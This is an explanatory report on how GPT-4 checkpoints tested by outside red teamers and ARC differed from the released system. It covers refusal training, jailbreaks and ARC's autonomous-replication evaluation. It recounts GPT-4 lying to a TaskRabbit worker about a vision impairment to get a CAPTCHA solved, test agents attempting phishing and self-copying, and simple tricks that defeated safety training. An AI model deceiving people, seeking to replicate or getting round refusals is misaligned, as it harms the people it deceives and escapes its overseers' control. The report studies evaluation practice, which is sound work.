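# The gap between the AI models that outside experts tested and the systems that were released, 2022 to 2023

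## Models, checkpoints and products: what outside testers were given

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting what should come next. The American company OpenAI released it in March 2023, both in its chatbot ChatGPT and as a service that other companies could build into their own software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company's published account of the model's risks, tests and safeguards, more than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and law probed the model for dangerous or faulty behaviour before its release. Structured testing of this kind is called red teaming.

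The experts tested early versions of GPT-4, and later ones with unfinished safeguards, while OpenAI was still changing the model. The public version had gone through more training. In roughly the six months after its release, OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to the web, released an updated GPT-4 and started letting users show the model pictures. A test result from this period, such as GPT-4 failing a task or readily explaining something dangerous, is therefore hard to use without knowing which version the tester had.

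### How a base model becomes a product

OpenAI trains its GPT models in two stages. The first, pre-training, produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The base model can do arithmetic, classify text and answer questions, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. *GPT-4*, OpenAI's launch announcement, explains that a base model may respond to a question in ways far from what the user intended, and that the prompt must be carefully worded to get it to answer the question at all.

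Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. For GPT-4, people first wrote examples of good responses, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. People then ranked several outputs for the same input, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second program that predicts how much the average rater would like a given output. Finally, a learning algorithm adjusted GPT-4 so that its outputs scored higher with the reward model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

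The same process trained the model to refuse some requests. OpenAI told its raters to reward refusals of certain kinds of request, and it also used GPT-4 as a classifier to provide further reward. The classifier compared outputs with a written rubric and sorted them into types, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, or disallowed content. The model earned reward for refusing requests that OpenAI knew to be harmful and for not refusing requests that it knew to be safe. Some of the training prompts came from the red teamers. After feedback from the experts, for example, OpenAI collected extra data to make GPT-4 better at refusing requests for the synthesis of dangerous chemicals. The testing was meant to lead to such changes, so a tester who found a bad answer was helping to make that finding out of date.

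A developer can save a model's current state at any stage. This saved state, called a checkpoint or snapshot, can be run and tested like a finished model. OpenAI's system card names two versions: GPT-4-early, which could follow instructions but had minimal safety measures, and GPT-4-launch, which was released to the public. OpenAI also tested several similar versions before its own staff ran adversarial tests on GPT-4-launch on 10 March 2023. Outsiders have little information to help them tell these versions apart, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, computing budget, dataset or training method.

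A released product includes more than the model's last checkpoint. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as the trained algorithm, and a system as one or more models joined to other components such as data inputs, software and interfaces. OpenAI deployed GPT-4 with usage rules, automated classifiers that looked for forbidden content, human reviewers, and staff who could warn, suspend or ban a user.

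Whether an output does harm can depend on where it appears. OpenAI gives the example of "I will kill you", which is unacceptable from a chatbot for children but may be fine in a story. Testers given only the bare model can see that it produced the sentence, but not which setting a user would see it in.

### Where the differences come from

The version of a model that outside experts test can differ from the released one because of further training, changed safeguards, or added tools and inputs. Updates after the release create new differences.

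Further training is the hardest of these to judge because OpenAI's own evidence is mixed. OpenAI found that the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and concluded that exam ability came mainly from pre-training. In the launch announcement, it went a little further, saying that without active effort, RLHF makes exam performance worse. If every ability came mainly from pre-training, an early checkpoint would be a fair guide to what the released model could do.

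It doesn't hold for every ability, though. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on TruthfulQA, a test that mixes true statements with tempting falsehoods. The gap became large after RLHF. The base model's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right, but post-training weakened that match.

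OpenAI reports that the final GPT-4 had a longer context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once) than the versions one group of outside testers had used, and that it was better at solving problems in some cases. Exam scores are weak evidence about performance on long tasks where these differences matter. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer, so OpenAI's statement about GPT-4's exam results is a poor guide to later models.

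Some safeguards change the model, while others control how people can use it. Refusal training changes how the model responds to harmful requests. Without changing the model, a content filter limits what reaches the user, and a ban limits how long the user can keep trying. OpenAI used both kinds of safeguard for GPT-4, in part because refusal training was not fully reliable. It said at launch that its changes to the model made bad behaviour harder to elicit but still possible, and that monitoring for abuse had to make up for some of this weakness. A tester working directly on an early checkpoint could encounter few trained refusals and no account bans, and would therefore see a much more permissive GPT-4 than a customer did.

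Tools and inputs can change what a system does without any change to the model. A language model on its own can only produce text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) points out that this text may contain useful instructions, but another process has to carry them out. Plugins did this, and they included a web browser, a tool for running code and services from other companies. ChatGPT received a description of each enabled plugin as part of the conversation and could then use the plugin. Testers could not have found the risks of browsing in a model with no browser, and OpenAI ran separate red-teaming exercises for plugins, with its own staff and with outsiders.

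A tester could also have a more capable system than most users got, even with an earlier model. One GPT-4 red teamer connected the model to a literature search, a molecule database, a web search, a planner for chemical synthesis and a tool that checked whether a compound was for sale. With these tools, the tester found purchasable alternatives to a chemical compound. The published example, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-4-early, starts from a leukaemia drug. ChatGPT offered no such tools on release day, although developers could build them.

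GPT-4 could accept images in March 2023, but OpenAI opened only text input to the public. The system card excluded image input from its scope, along with custom fine-tuning, the extra training a customer might do on the model for a special purpose.

Updates are less visible to users, since the name can stay the same. Developers request GPT-4 by name through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. From the start, the name "gpt-4" referred to whichever version OpenAI had assigned to it, and OpenAI said it would automatically switch the name to newer versions. Developers who wanted to keep using the March version had to request "gpt-4-0314".

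OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced the first change in June. It introduced gpt-4-0613, which had extra training to recognise when a request called for an outside function and to write the structured text needed to call it. Applications using the plain name "gpt-4" were to switch to the new version on 27 June. In a note of 20 July, OpenAI added that most of its measurements had improved with the new versions but that some tasks might have got worse, and said this was why it let API users stay on a fixed version. One researcher testing "gpt-4" in May 2023 and another testing it in July could therefore be reporting accurately on different models.

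### Four kinds of access for testers

OpenAI has used outside red teamers for its major releases since the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. The paper by Ahmad and colleagues sorts the versions that these testers can receive into four kinds and describes the advantages and drawbacks of each. The paper is a retrospective dated 21 November 2024, some twenty months after the release of GPT-4, so it is good evidence of what OpenAI had concluded by then but not of what the company told its testers in 2022.

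| What testers receive | What it helps with | Drawback according to Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A model or snapshot before release, without mitigations (measures meant to reduce harm) | Spotting new capabilities early; guiding the first rounds of post-training | Without post-training, models are harder to use and generally don't show all they could do. They don't represent the safety profile of the production model, and running them may take separate technical work |
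| A model before release, with partial mitigations | Testing some refusals, and capabilities that post-training adds | Does not represent the safety profile of the production model |
| A model before release, with mitigations in the model and the system | Testing some of the safeguards around the model as well | May not fully represent the production safety profile; rule enforcement, or detection of and response to abuse, may be missing |
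| The model and system after release | Testing what users really meet, including tools and enforcement | Findings arrive after users already have access |

The experts who tested GPT-4 belong in the first two rows of the table, or somewhere between them. OpenAI says they had early versions, including GPT-4-early, and then precursors of GPT-4-launch with mitigations still in development. GPT-4-early doesn't fit the table neatly because it had enough post-training to follow instructions but almost none of the safeguards. That post-training meant the experts didn't have to work with the base model, which red teamers had found hard to use.

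For the two middle rows, the table lists only the safety profile as a drawback, which seems too narrow. In the surrounding text, Ahmad and colleagues say that early results can become obsolete through improved capabilities as well as added safeguards, and that early snapshots may not give the most representative responses. With GPT-4, OpenAI both added refusals and reported better problem-solving in the final version. In the last row, the table describes testing after release as fully representing the safety profile in production. Ahmad and colleagues warn in their limitations section, however, that models and systems change quite often once they are in use, so the results are fully representative only until the next update.

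Early testing still has value. A developer that wants to know how dangerous a model is without safeguards has to test it before adding them, and open-ended searches for new risks are most useful while there is still time to act on what they find. But it is a mistake to read the results as a description of the product. Testing shortly before release, with the safeguards in place, comes closest to both finding risks in time and describing the product, though even then enforcement measures may be missing.

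OpenAI was still giving testers unfinished versions in 2024. Its *GPT-4o System Card* reports that more than 100 outside red teamers had access to snapshots of the model at different stages of training and safety work, from early March to late June of that year.

### The dates for GPT-4

OpenAI writes that GPT-4 "finished training" in August 2022, presumably meaning pre-training, since the company later retrained the model using the experts' findings. The release date comes from a same-day news report, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023), and is consistent with the version number 0314.

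OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) states that training of GPT-4 with vision finished in 2022 and early access began in March 2023. OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) announced general access to image input on 25 September, for Plus and Enterprise customers over the following two weeks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training, and OpenAI begins to recruit outside experts |
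| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 with text input only |
| 23 March 2023 | OpenAI announces ChatGPT plugins, first for a small set of users |
| 13 June 2023 | OpenAI introduces gpt-4-0613; the plain name "gpt-4" is due to switch to it on 27 June |
| 25 September 2023 | OpenAI announces image input in ChatGPT |

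## GPT-4 before and after safety training

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the model seven months later. The first version they tested would help plan violence when asked, while the released version usually refused. Testers who followed the model over those months generally agree that it became safer. It is harder to say how much safer, because OpenAI published few measurements of the change and does not report that any outsider tested the final version before release.

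### The testers and their terms

OpenAI thanks 41 of its more than 50 experts by name in the system card. It chose people with research or work experience in areas that it considered risky, including disinformation, nuclear weapons, education and healthcare. It says this favoured people with a lot of higher education or industry experience, who typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought the selection probably also favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

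Most of what is known about the testers' terms comes from the press. *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a report for the Financial Times, drew on interviews with more than a dozen of the testers. The experts each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and OpenAI paid most of the interviewees about $100 an hour. If 50 people had all worked those hours, the total would have been between 500 and 2,000 hours. That isn't much time to cover risks ranging from hate speech to nuclear weapons, although OpenAI's own staff were also testing the model.

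At least one tester doesn't fit this description. Nathan Labenz, co-founder of the video company Waymark, got access in August 2022 as an OpenAI customer and then asked to join the red team. In his November 2023 essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Labenz writes that he worked on GPT-4 for 80 hours a week for two months without pay. That is roughly 700 hours, or as much as 17 testers working the longest hours Murgia reports.

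Labenz thought poorly of the programme. He counted only about 30 participants, half of them engaged, and said most had little skill in writing prompts, the text that a user gives a model. OpenAI offered them little guidance and, he added on the 80,000 Hours podcast, told them not to run benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Some testers reported poor results. One saw no improvement over the much older GPT-3, though Labenz thought a better prompt would have shown a large one.

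Labenz's account warrants some caution. He saw only about two months of the testing, so his count of 30 testers is compatible with OpenAI's 50 if more joined later. OpenAI also removed him from the programme after learning that he had discussed the model with people outside the company. This could have made his account more critical, though he went on to praise much of OpenAI's later safety work. Murgia found that many testers considered OpenAI's assessment rigorous.

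Still, if he is even partly right about the prompting, the red team's reports of what GPT-4 could not do are less reliable than its reports of what the model could do. A tester who gets a harmful answer has shown that the model can produce one, however clumsy the prompt, but a useless answer may only mean that the tester asked badly.

### Which versions they had

OpenAI says it ran the red teaming in rounds, in which it guessed where the worst risks lay, had people test those areas, added mitigations and tested again. The experts tested versions including GPT-4-early and precursors of GPT-4-launch, but OpenAI does not say who tested which version in which round. OpenAI warns in the system card that the discussion of risks will "often" refer to GPT-4-early, but it attributes many of the findings only to "GPT-4" or "the model".

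In the weapons section of the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI reports that red teamers put a set of questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and that GPT-4 cut the research time, in some cases by several hours, without a loss of accuracy. OpenAI doesn't say how many questions or testers there were, or which version of GPT-4 they used. Gaulkin (2023) notes in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that there was no rigorous comparison of speed. The finding is therefore best read as a plausible observation about an unknown version of the model. If the testers used GPT-4-early, the released model might have refused to answer even the first question.

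A second finding in the same part of the card is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that red teamers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. Yet Andrew White, a chemical engineer on the red team, told Murgia that he had used GPT-4 to suggest a new compound that could act as a chemical weapon. White had connected the model to outside tools, which may explain the difference. He may also have used a different version of the model, or OpenAI may have meant something more demanding by "engineer".

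The system card is a little clearer on cybersecurity. Outside specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some software vulnerabilities if the code fit in its context, but that it was poor at building exploits for them. The printed example, in which the model lists the security flaws in a piece of code, comes from GPT-4-launch, so the released model had at least that ability.

Lauren Kahn, a tester who studied military uses of AI at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Gaulkin that she spent about 10 hours with the model, largely on what she called the "non-safety" version. Labenz told 80,000 Hours that he saw three or four versions in his two months. In *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded two weeks after the release, Labenz said his group worked in a plain text-completion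 page because ChatGPT did not exist yet. Their version could take in 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and he never saw the 32,000-token version.

The only adversarial testing of GPT-4-launch that OpenAI reports is its own, on 10 March 2023, four days before the release. OpenAI disclosed this only after the launch, in an edited copy of the system card on its website. The version attached to the technical report, dated 14 March, lacks the sentence and gives no date for any test of the final model. That version is the better guide to what the public could learn at the time.

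The gap between the last precursor and the final model may have been small. If outsiders had one of the similar versions that OpenAI tested in the run-up to 10 March, their results might apply to GPT-4-launch almost unchanged. But the card gives no dates for the precursors. Testers who stopped in October 2022 and February 2023 would both have tested a "precursor", even though the later model would have had four more months of training.

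### How OpenAI turned findings into refusals

The first version Labenz used would answer anything, and he believed this was because OpenAI had trained it with human feedback to be purely helpful. He thought people had given high scores to responses that did what the user wanted, however terrible the request. This was a guess, because OpenAI told testers nothing about its methods, but it fits OpenAI's description of GPT-4-early.

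To change this behaviour, OpenAI first collected a large number of prompts, including some that the model should refuse and some that it should answer. Most came from people using OpenAI's existing products, with their consent. The rest came from the red teamers, OpenAI's own models and other datasets. Automatic filters, GPT-4 itself and human reviewers then sorted the prompts by the kind of content they asked for. OpenAI used them to train GPT-4 through the usual stages of RLHF, adapted for safety. It added machine-written refusals, in the style that it wanted, to the human-written examples that GPT-4 learned to imitate. The later stages could reward only what the model produced, so it first had to learn to produce such refusals at least occasionally. For some of the safety prompts, OpenAI then supplemented the reward model's score with one from the classifier with a written rubric, which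 OpenAI calls a rule-based reward model.

OpenAI added the rules because the rankings alone left the model unreliable. Where the instructions to trainers were vague, the model might give advice on committing a crime or refuse a harmless request. In an example OpenAI published, an early version is asked where to find cheap cigarettes, and it refuses and gives a short lecture on smoking. The later version gives a health warning and then suggests some places to buy them.

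A rule-based reward model was GPT-4 with a set of instructions and no special training. It always received the answer and the rubric, but not necessarily the user's prompt. The rubric that OpenAI published starts with questions about whether the answer is a refusal, whether it gives reasons, and whether it contains harmful content. The reward model then had to choose one of 18 lettered descriptions, which included an apology with no reasons, a refusal that explains which safety rule is behind it, and several kinds of harmful content. The reward depended on the letter and on whether OpenAI knew the prompt to be harmful or safe.

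The two scores could conflict, for instance if trainers had tended to prefer helpful answers to requests that the rules forbade. OpenAI rewrote some of the conflicting rankings and calculated how much weight the rule-based score needed to overcome the reward model's unwanted preferences.

The model could also do well on harmful requests simply by refusing anything that sounded dangerous. To prevent this, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden prompts into acceptable ones that were as similar as possible, and used the rule-based classifier to check that GPT-4 was not refusing them. It also asked trainers to try to get around the refusals, and trained the model on their rankings of the results. This made the model more robust, according to OpenAI, but did not fully solve jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training.

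The method has some weaknesses. Rules only cover what their writers thought to include. GPT-4 also graded its own answers, so a harmful answer that it failed to recognise as harmful may not have been penalised. This possibility is inferred from the design, and OpenAI does not report how often it happened. OpenAI also designed and tested most of its mitigations in English, from an American point of view. It had some evidence that they carried over to other languages, but had not tested this robustly.

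Before adding any of these safeguards, OpenAI had filtered erotic text out of the pre-training data, so GPT-4-early would have had that protection too. By OpenAI's account, GPT-4-early was also already refusing some innocent requests, which is hard to reconcile with Labenz's description of a model that would do anything. OpenAI gave testers more than one early version, so Labenz may have used a different model from the one in the cigarette example, even though he identifies his as GPT-4-early.

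### Evidence from OpenAI that the training worked

The card shows how GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch responded to seven harmful requests, including requests for help with mass killing, money laundering and buying unlicensed guns. GPT-4-early complied with them, while GPT-4-launch refused six. The seventh was a request for a hateful statement about Jews that would get past Twitter's moderators, and GPT-4-launch wrote one in rather formal English. In another example, both versions wrote a program to score people's attractiveness by gender and race. OpenAI comments on this example that adding caveats may not be enough to discourage unsafe use.

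OpenAI states that it cherry-picked these examples to illustrate types of risk. They are also close to useless as a measurement. OpenAI chose prompts that had already led to harmful output from GPT-4-early, so that version was certain to fail in the comparison. A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, as OpenAI notes beside the cigarette example, so even an unchanged model would probably refuse a few of these requests on a second try and look improved.

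Because OpenAI used some of the red teamers' prompts in safety training, GPT-4-launch may have been trained on the same prompts that OpenAI presents as evidence, or on similar ones. One example is an expert's prompt about making a dangerous chemical, a subject on which OpenAI had collected extra training data after the experts' feedback. The example is good evidence that OpenAI acted on that feedback, but weak evidence of how the model would respond to a request that nobody on the red team had thought of.

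OpenAI reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did, and that it responded to sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, in line with company policy 29% more often. On the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

These figures compare GPT-4 with an older, weaker model, not with GPT-4-early. This is easy to miss because OpenAI introduces them by saying that its methods made GPT-4 safer than versions of the model without those methods. The older model had different pre-training and some safety training of its own, so the figures show that GPT-4 was safer than its predecessor by these measures, but not how much of the difference came from the mitigations.

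The 82% reduction is relative, so if GPT-3.5 had complied with 40 out of every 100 forbidden requests, GPT-4 would still have complied with about 7. A user who is refused can also ask again. Researchers use RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence fragments from the web, to measure how often a model's own text turns toxic. It doesn't measure whether the model will help someone who asks for help with a crime.

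The comparison with GPT-3.5 may understate the effect of OpenAI's safety training. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, running on GPT-3.5, Labenz immediately tried his old red-team prompts on it. He told 80,000 Hours that its safeguards were easy enough to break but far better than anything he had seen while testing GPT-4. If he is right, GPT-3.5 as released was much safer than GPT-4-early, and the drop in harmful answers from GPT-4-early to GPT-4-launch was probably larger than the 82% drop from GPT-3.5. This inference rests on one person's impressions, and OpenAI may have used a different GPT-3.5 model in its comparison from the one he tried.

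OpenAI could probably have shown how GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch differed on harmful requests by running its own internal tests on both. These tests measured how likely a model was to produce hate speech, advice on self-harm or advice on illegal acts, and OpenAI had built them partly to compare checkpoints during training. The system card compares GPT-4 with "an earlier version" on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats tempting falsehoods, but gives no such figure for harmful requests.

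### What testers saw change

No measurements of the change have been published, so the testers' accounts are the next best source. Kahn and other security testers told Murgia that the model's responses became considerably safer while they were testing it. Kahn was surprised at first by how detailed its instructions were when she looked into cyberattacks on military systems. But she told Gaulkin that "I didn't think it was that scary", and that GPT-4 was one more tool for malicious people who exist anyway. Refusals can't explain this mild verdict, because she worked mostly without the safeguards. She was judging what the model could do when it complied, based on about 10 hours of testing.

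Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language in AI models at Carnegie Mellon University, thought OpenAI had done a "pretty darn good job" of removing overt toxicity. He tried hard to get the model to recommend conversion therapy, at one point posing as a religious person, but it kept pushing back. Murgia does not say which version Sap tested, so his account is good evidence that some version behaved well, but weaker evidence that training had improved it.

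OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that both GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch continued to reinforce social biases. Roya Pakzad, a researcher on technology and human rights, tested the model in English and Farsi and found overt stereotypes about marginalised groups even in the later versions. The model also made up more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, got prejudiced answers when he asked about particular groups. Refusal training was unlikely to fix this, because it teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, and the model can also give stereotyped answers to innocent questions.

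Labenz gives the most detailed account of a safeguard failing. Late in his two months of testing, OpenAI gave the testers a version with "-safety" in its name and told them to expect it to refuse all unsafe categories of request. Labenz writes that it failed when he asked it how to kill as many people as possible. In his longer account to 80,000 Hours, which differs slightly, the model refused the question when he asked it plainly but answered as soon as he tried a very simple trick. Every other trick of that kind he tried also worked. OpenAI's staff replied that they could not reproduce the problem, and he says he had plenty of screenshots to show them.

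By this account, the trained model recognised little more than the most obvious form of a harmful request. But he was testing it in the autumn of 2022, several months before the release, and OpenAI told him that he was seeing an early stage of the work. His later experience supports this. Two weeks after GPT-4 came out, he told The Cognitive Revolution that, as far as he had seen, it would no longer help with anything violent. He had also reported several remaining weaknesses to OpenAI in the first week after the release.

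One problem that Labenz found during the red teaming did remain after release. He had written a prompt asking the model to play a criminal who tricks someone into giving away private information. The prompt did not disguise the crime. Labenz submitted it to OpenAI in the required format, kept a copy, and ran it again whenever a new version of GPT-4 appeared. It worked without a jailbreak on the early version, the launch version and the June 2023 update, and he reported it to OpenAI each time. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, was the first version to refuse, but it still complied when he described the task in blander terms.

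Labenz's evidence is a single prompt, which he reports because it kept working, so in a sense he has cherry-picked too. He also doesn't know what would have happened to someone who used it on a large scale. He asked OpenAI whether it could detect such use and got no answer. His test has an advantage over OpenAI's headline figures because he gave the same request to successive versions of the same model.

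Reporting a problem to OpenAI did not guarantee a fix. OpenAI said that it had trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests and had made harmful output harder to get, but it also published examples of jailbreaks that worked on GPT-4-launch. One of these used a hostile system message, the text in which a developer tells the model how to behave. Murgia therefore goes too far in writing that the red team's alarming findings allowed OpenAI to ensure that such results would not appear in the public release.

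### What the card left out

The card does not cover image input or custom fine-tuning. Labenz told The Cognitive Revolution that his group had no access to image input. This limit was reasonable on the day of release, since the public could only send GPT-4 text.

The omission of fine-tuning matters more, because fine-tuning acts directly on the behaviour that the safety work had changed. OpenAI writes in the card that fine-tuning can modify a model's behaviour, while the abilities from pre-training, including the potential to produce harmful content, "remain latent". On that view, GPT-4-launch still had most of the abilities that alarmed the testers in GPT-4-early, but had been trained to refuse harmful requests. A customer who could train the model further might weaken those refusals, on purpose or by accident.

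Fine-tuning could also add knowledge. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Cambridge, told Gaulkin he worried that if a version of GPT-4 without safeguards ever became public, people could train it on specialised chemistry or on information about a particular target.

OpenAI opened fine-tuning slowly, starting with GPT-3.5 in August 2023. Labenz told 80,000 Hours that by that November the company was only starting to let customers fine-tune GPT-4, and only those who had already fine-tuned GPT-3.5. The refusals described in the system card are those of GPT-4 as OpenAI trained it, so a version fine-tuned by a customer would need its own tests.

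## The Alignment Research Center's test of autonomous replication

Most of the red team tried to get harmful or faulty answers out of GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, instead looked for a danger that OpenAI called speculative. ARC tested whether GPT-4, running in a simple program able to execute code, could gain money and computing power and copy itself to new machines without a person directing it.

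The GPT-4 versions that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested were ineffective at autonomous replication. ARC never had access to the version that OpenAI later released, which was better in some of the ways that had limited the earlier versions. This is the best-documented case from the period of a negative finding (a model failing to do something) on a version that the public never used.

Beth Barnes, who had previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, ran the project. ARC's chief executive, Paul Christiano, advised it, according to an early web page of the team, now called METR. Barnes later said on the podcast AXRP that OpenAI had approached the team as part of its general red-teaming programme (Filan, 2024, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*).

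### How the test worked

ARC wrote a program that carried out commands GPT-4 generated. The prompt included a statement that the model was running on a rented server, a goal and a list of available commands. After each command, the program added the result to the prompt and ran the model again to get the next one. The model could run code, reason in writing before acting, and hand parts of a task to fresh copies of itself. Researchers call a program like this scaffolding, and the model and its scaffolding together an agent.

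ARC wanted to know whether such an agent, with a little money and an account with a language-model service, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. Staff first had the model write plans and judged whether these could plausibly work. They then took it through individual steps, such as renting and setting up a server, with a researcher supervising. The tasks that OpenAI lists include installing an open-source language model on a new server and phishing, which means tricking someone into giving away a password. The phishing targets had agreed to take part or worked for ARC. ARC's conclusion therefore rests mainly on GPT-4's performance on parts of the job rather than on an attempt at the whole job.

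In one test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. This showed that GPT-4 could do one part of the larger task, getting help from a person by lying. But ARC had given the model a hint about using the site, and Barnes told Filan that her team had not thought the exchange significant.

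Barnes explained in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine Asterisk, that ARC had also helped the model by having a person stand in for a web browser, describing pages and clicking on things when the model asked. Sometimes the model wrote several options and a person picked the most promising one. The testers had no way to fine-tune the model, so they tried to pick out the mistakes that fine-tuning would probably remove, corrected those by hand, and watched whether the model then succeeded.

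GPT-4-early often wrote as if its context included text that was not there. Barnes told Filan she suspected it had learned this in pre-training, from web pages that were missing images or other parts. She thought some simple training would fix the problem, so the testers corrected the error whenever it occurred. GPT-4-early also lost track of instructions from the start of its context, and the testers tried reminding it. When they fixed one problem, the model would fail in some other way.

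That pattern makes the result stronger than a plain failure would be. If the model had lacked only a browser, or only a good memory for instructions, one correction would have been enough. Barnes also thinks her team mostly picked the right faults to correct. Models gained a browser with the plugins of March 2023, and by 2024 they had largely stopped referring to text that wasn't there.

Still, a person correcting mistakes is a poor substitute for training the model, and Barnes conceded that the method was "not very rigorous". In a rigorous test, she said, the testers would have all the tools for getting the best out of a model, use them on one set of tasks, and then measure the model on a different set. Without fine-tuning, a tester can also get a very misleading result for a mundane reason, such as writing prompts in a different format from the one the developer used in training. ARC had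 to assume that no such problem had affected its results.

### Two conclusions in one system card

OpenAI says in the detailed section of its system card that ARC had access to several early versions of GPT-4, but could not fine-tune them and did not have the final version. It adds that the final version had a longer context and was better at problem-solving, and that these improvements were relevant to some of the factors that had limited the earlier versions.

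Context length matters a great deal for this kind of agent because every reasoning step, command and result is added to the prompt. A long task eventually fills the context, and the agent must then continue without its earliest steps or hand work to a copy that doesn't have them. A model with a longer context can keep more of the task in its prompt, even if it reasons no better.

In the same system card, OpenAI draws two different conclusions from ARC's work. In the overview, it writes that "the current model is probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources by itself. In the detailed section, it writes that ARC will need to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone can make "a reliable judgement" about GPT-4-launch. Someone who read only the overview the day GPT-4 came out would naturally have taken "the current model" to mean the released one.

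The claim in the detailed section is sounder. When a model fails a test, the failure is evidence about that version, with the tools it had and the effort the testers made. Applying the result to a later version requires some reason to think that version is no better at the things that went wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that it had reason to think the later version would be better at them.

The lack of fine-tuning weakens the conclusion even for the versions that ARC did test, because those models might have done better after some training on the tasks. Testing GPT-4-launch without fine-tuning would have resolved the difference between versions but not this problem, which is presumably why OpenAI asks for both fine-tuning and a test of the launch version.

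The overview may still have been right. Barnes recalled that the model had seemed very far from being able to do these things. If the early versions were far from succeeding and the final version was only a little better, the final version would have failed too. But the card doesn't show how close the early versions came or how much the final version improved. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks ARC ran, how often the model failed, or which early version failed at what. The "probably" in the overview therefore rests on the judgement of people who had seen the tests, which readers couldn't check.

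### The argument over the test

People who read the card closely objected within days of the release. One critic pointed out that OpenAI had deployed a more capable version than the one ARC tested, and thought this defeated the entire point of testing. Another thought the lack of fine-tuning greatly weakened the result, and regretted that fine-tuning access would come only after the launch, if at all. Others thought the test was reckless because it gave a model with unknown abilities access to the internet.

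ARC's side replied that the evaluations did not yet provide convincing evidence about dangerous capabilities, and that fine-tuning might be the most important missing piece. It saw the work mainly as practice, to learn how to do such evaluations and build the ability to do them. ARC eventually wanted thorough evaluations to inform companies' decisions before they deployed a model, and even before they trained one. In response to the concern that the test was reckless, ARC's side argued that a supervised test was much less likely to end in disaster than the release that was coming anyway.

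Barnes gave Filan much the same account in 2024. She called the work with AI companies "research collaborations, not audits", and said her team had no power to tell the companies what to do. The team did its evaluations under non-disclosure agreements and had to ask permission afterwards to publish research based on them. When she left OpenAI, Barnes had also signed an agreement not to disparage the company. She said she had understood it to allow true and reasonable criticism, and that the non-disclosure terms covered most of what she might have wanted to say anyway.

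Anyone who gives this reply accepts the critics' main point, because a negative result from a practice test could not reassure anyone about the model that OpenAI released. ARC does not seem to have claimed that it could. OpenAI came closer to claiming this by presenting the result in its overview as a conclusion about the current model.

Testing an early version could still have warned OpenAI of a danger before the release. If that version had set up a working copy of itself and paid for the server, the final version could very likely have done so as well. But a failure by the early version couldn't show that the final version would also fail.

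GPT-4-launch might also have done worse on some tasks than the versions ARC tested. One commenter noted that a model OpenAI had trained to be honest might be worse at deceiving people. GPT-4-launch could therefore have been more able to replicate than the tested versions, but less willing to take some of the steps. ARC was mainly interested in ability, since a refusal that a user can get around offers little protection. Barnes told Asterisk that refusals weren't yet a significant obstacle to her team's tests.

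### Testing the released version

Barnes's team later tested the version that OpenAI released. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) compared it with a pre-release version of GPT-4 from the red-teaming programme, and also tested Claude, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The paper is dated December 2023, but Barnes announced the report on 1 August, according to *METR (org)*, an online index of posts about the group.

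The researchers built four agents and gave each the same 12 tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The easiest task was finding a password in the files on a server. Others included making a phone call through an online service, creating a Bitcoin wallet and counting the dogs in a picture. The hardest included carrying out a phishing attack on a student, who had consented to the test, and retraining an open-source model to handle longer texts.

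All 12 tasks were meant to be easier than surviving and spreading in the real world. The researchers were fairly confident that an agent that could do that would complete most or all of them. An agent that failed most of the tasks was therefore very unlikely to be able to replicate, and the researchers did not need to let it try.

The agents got much less human help than ARC had given GPT-4 before the release. They generally worked by themselves, with a real browsing tool in place of a person. Supervisors stepped in to prevent harm, deal with faults in the tools and get past refusals, because the researchers wanted to measure what the agents could do, not what they were inclined to do. The best agent refused ten times during its phishing attempt, about 6% of its actions. The scores therefore indicate what the released models could do, and a customer who ran into those refusals would have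 got less out of them.

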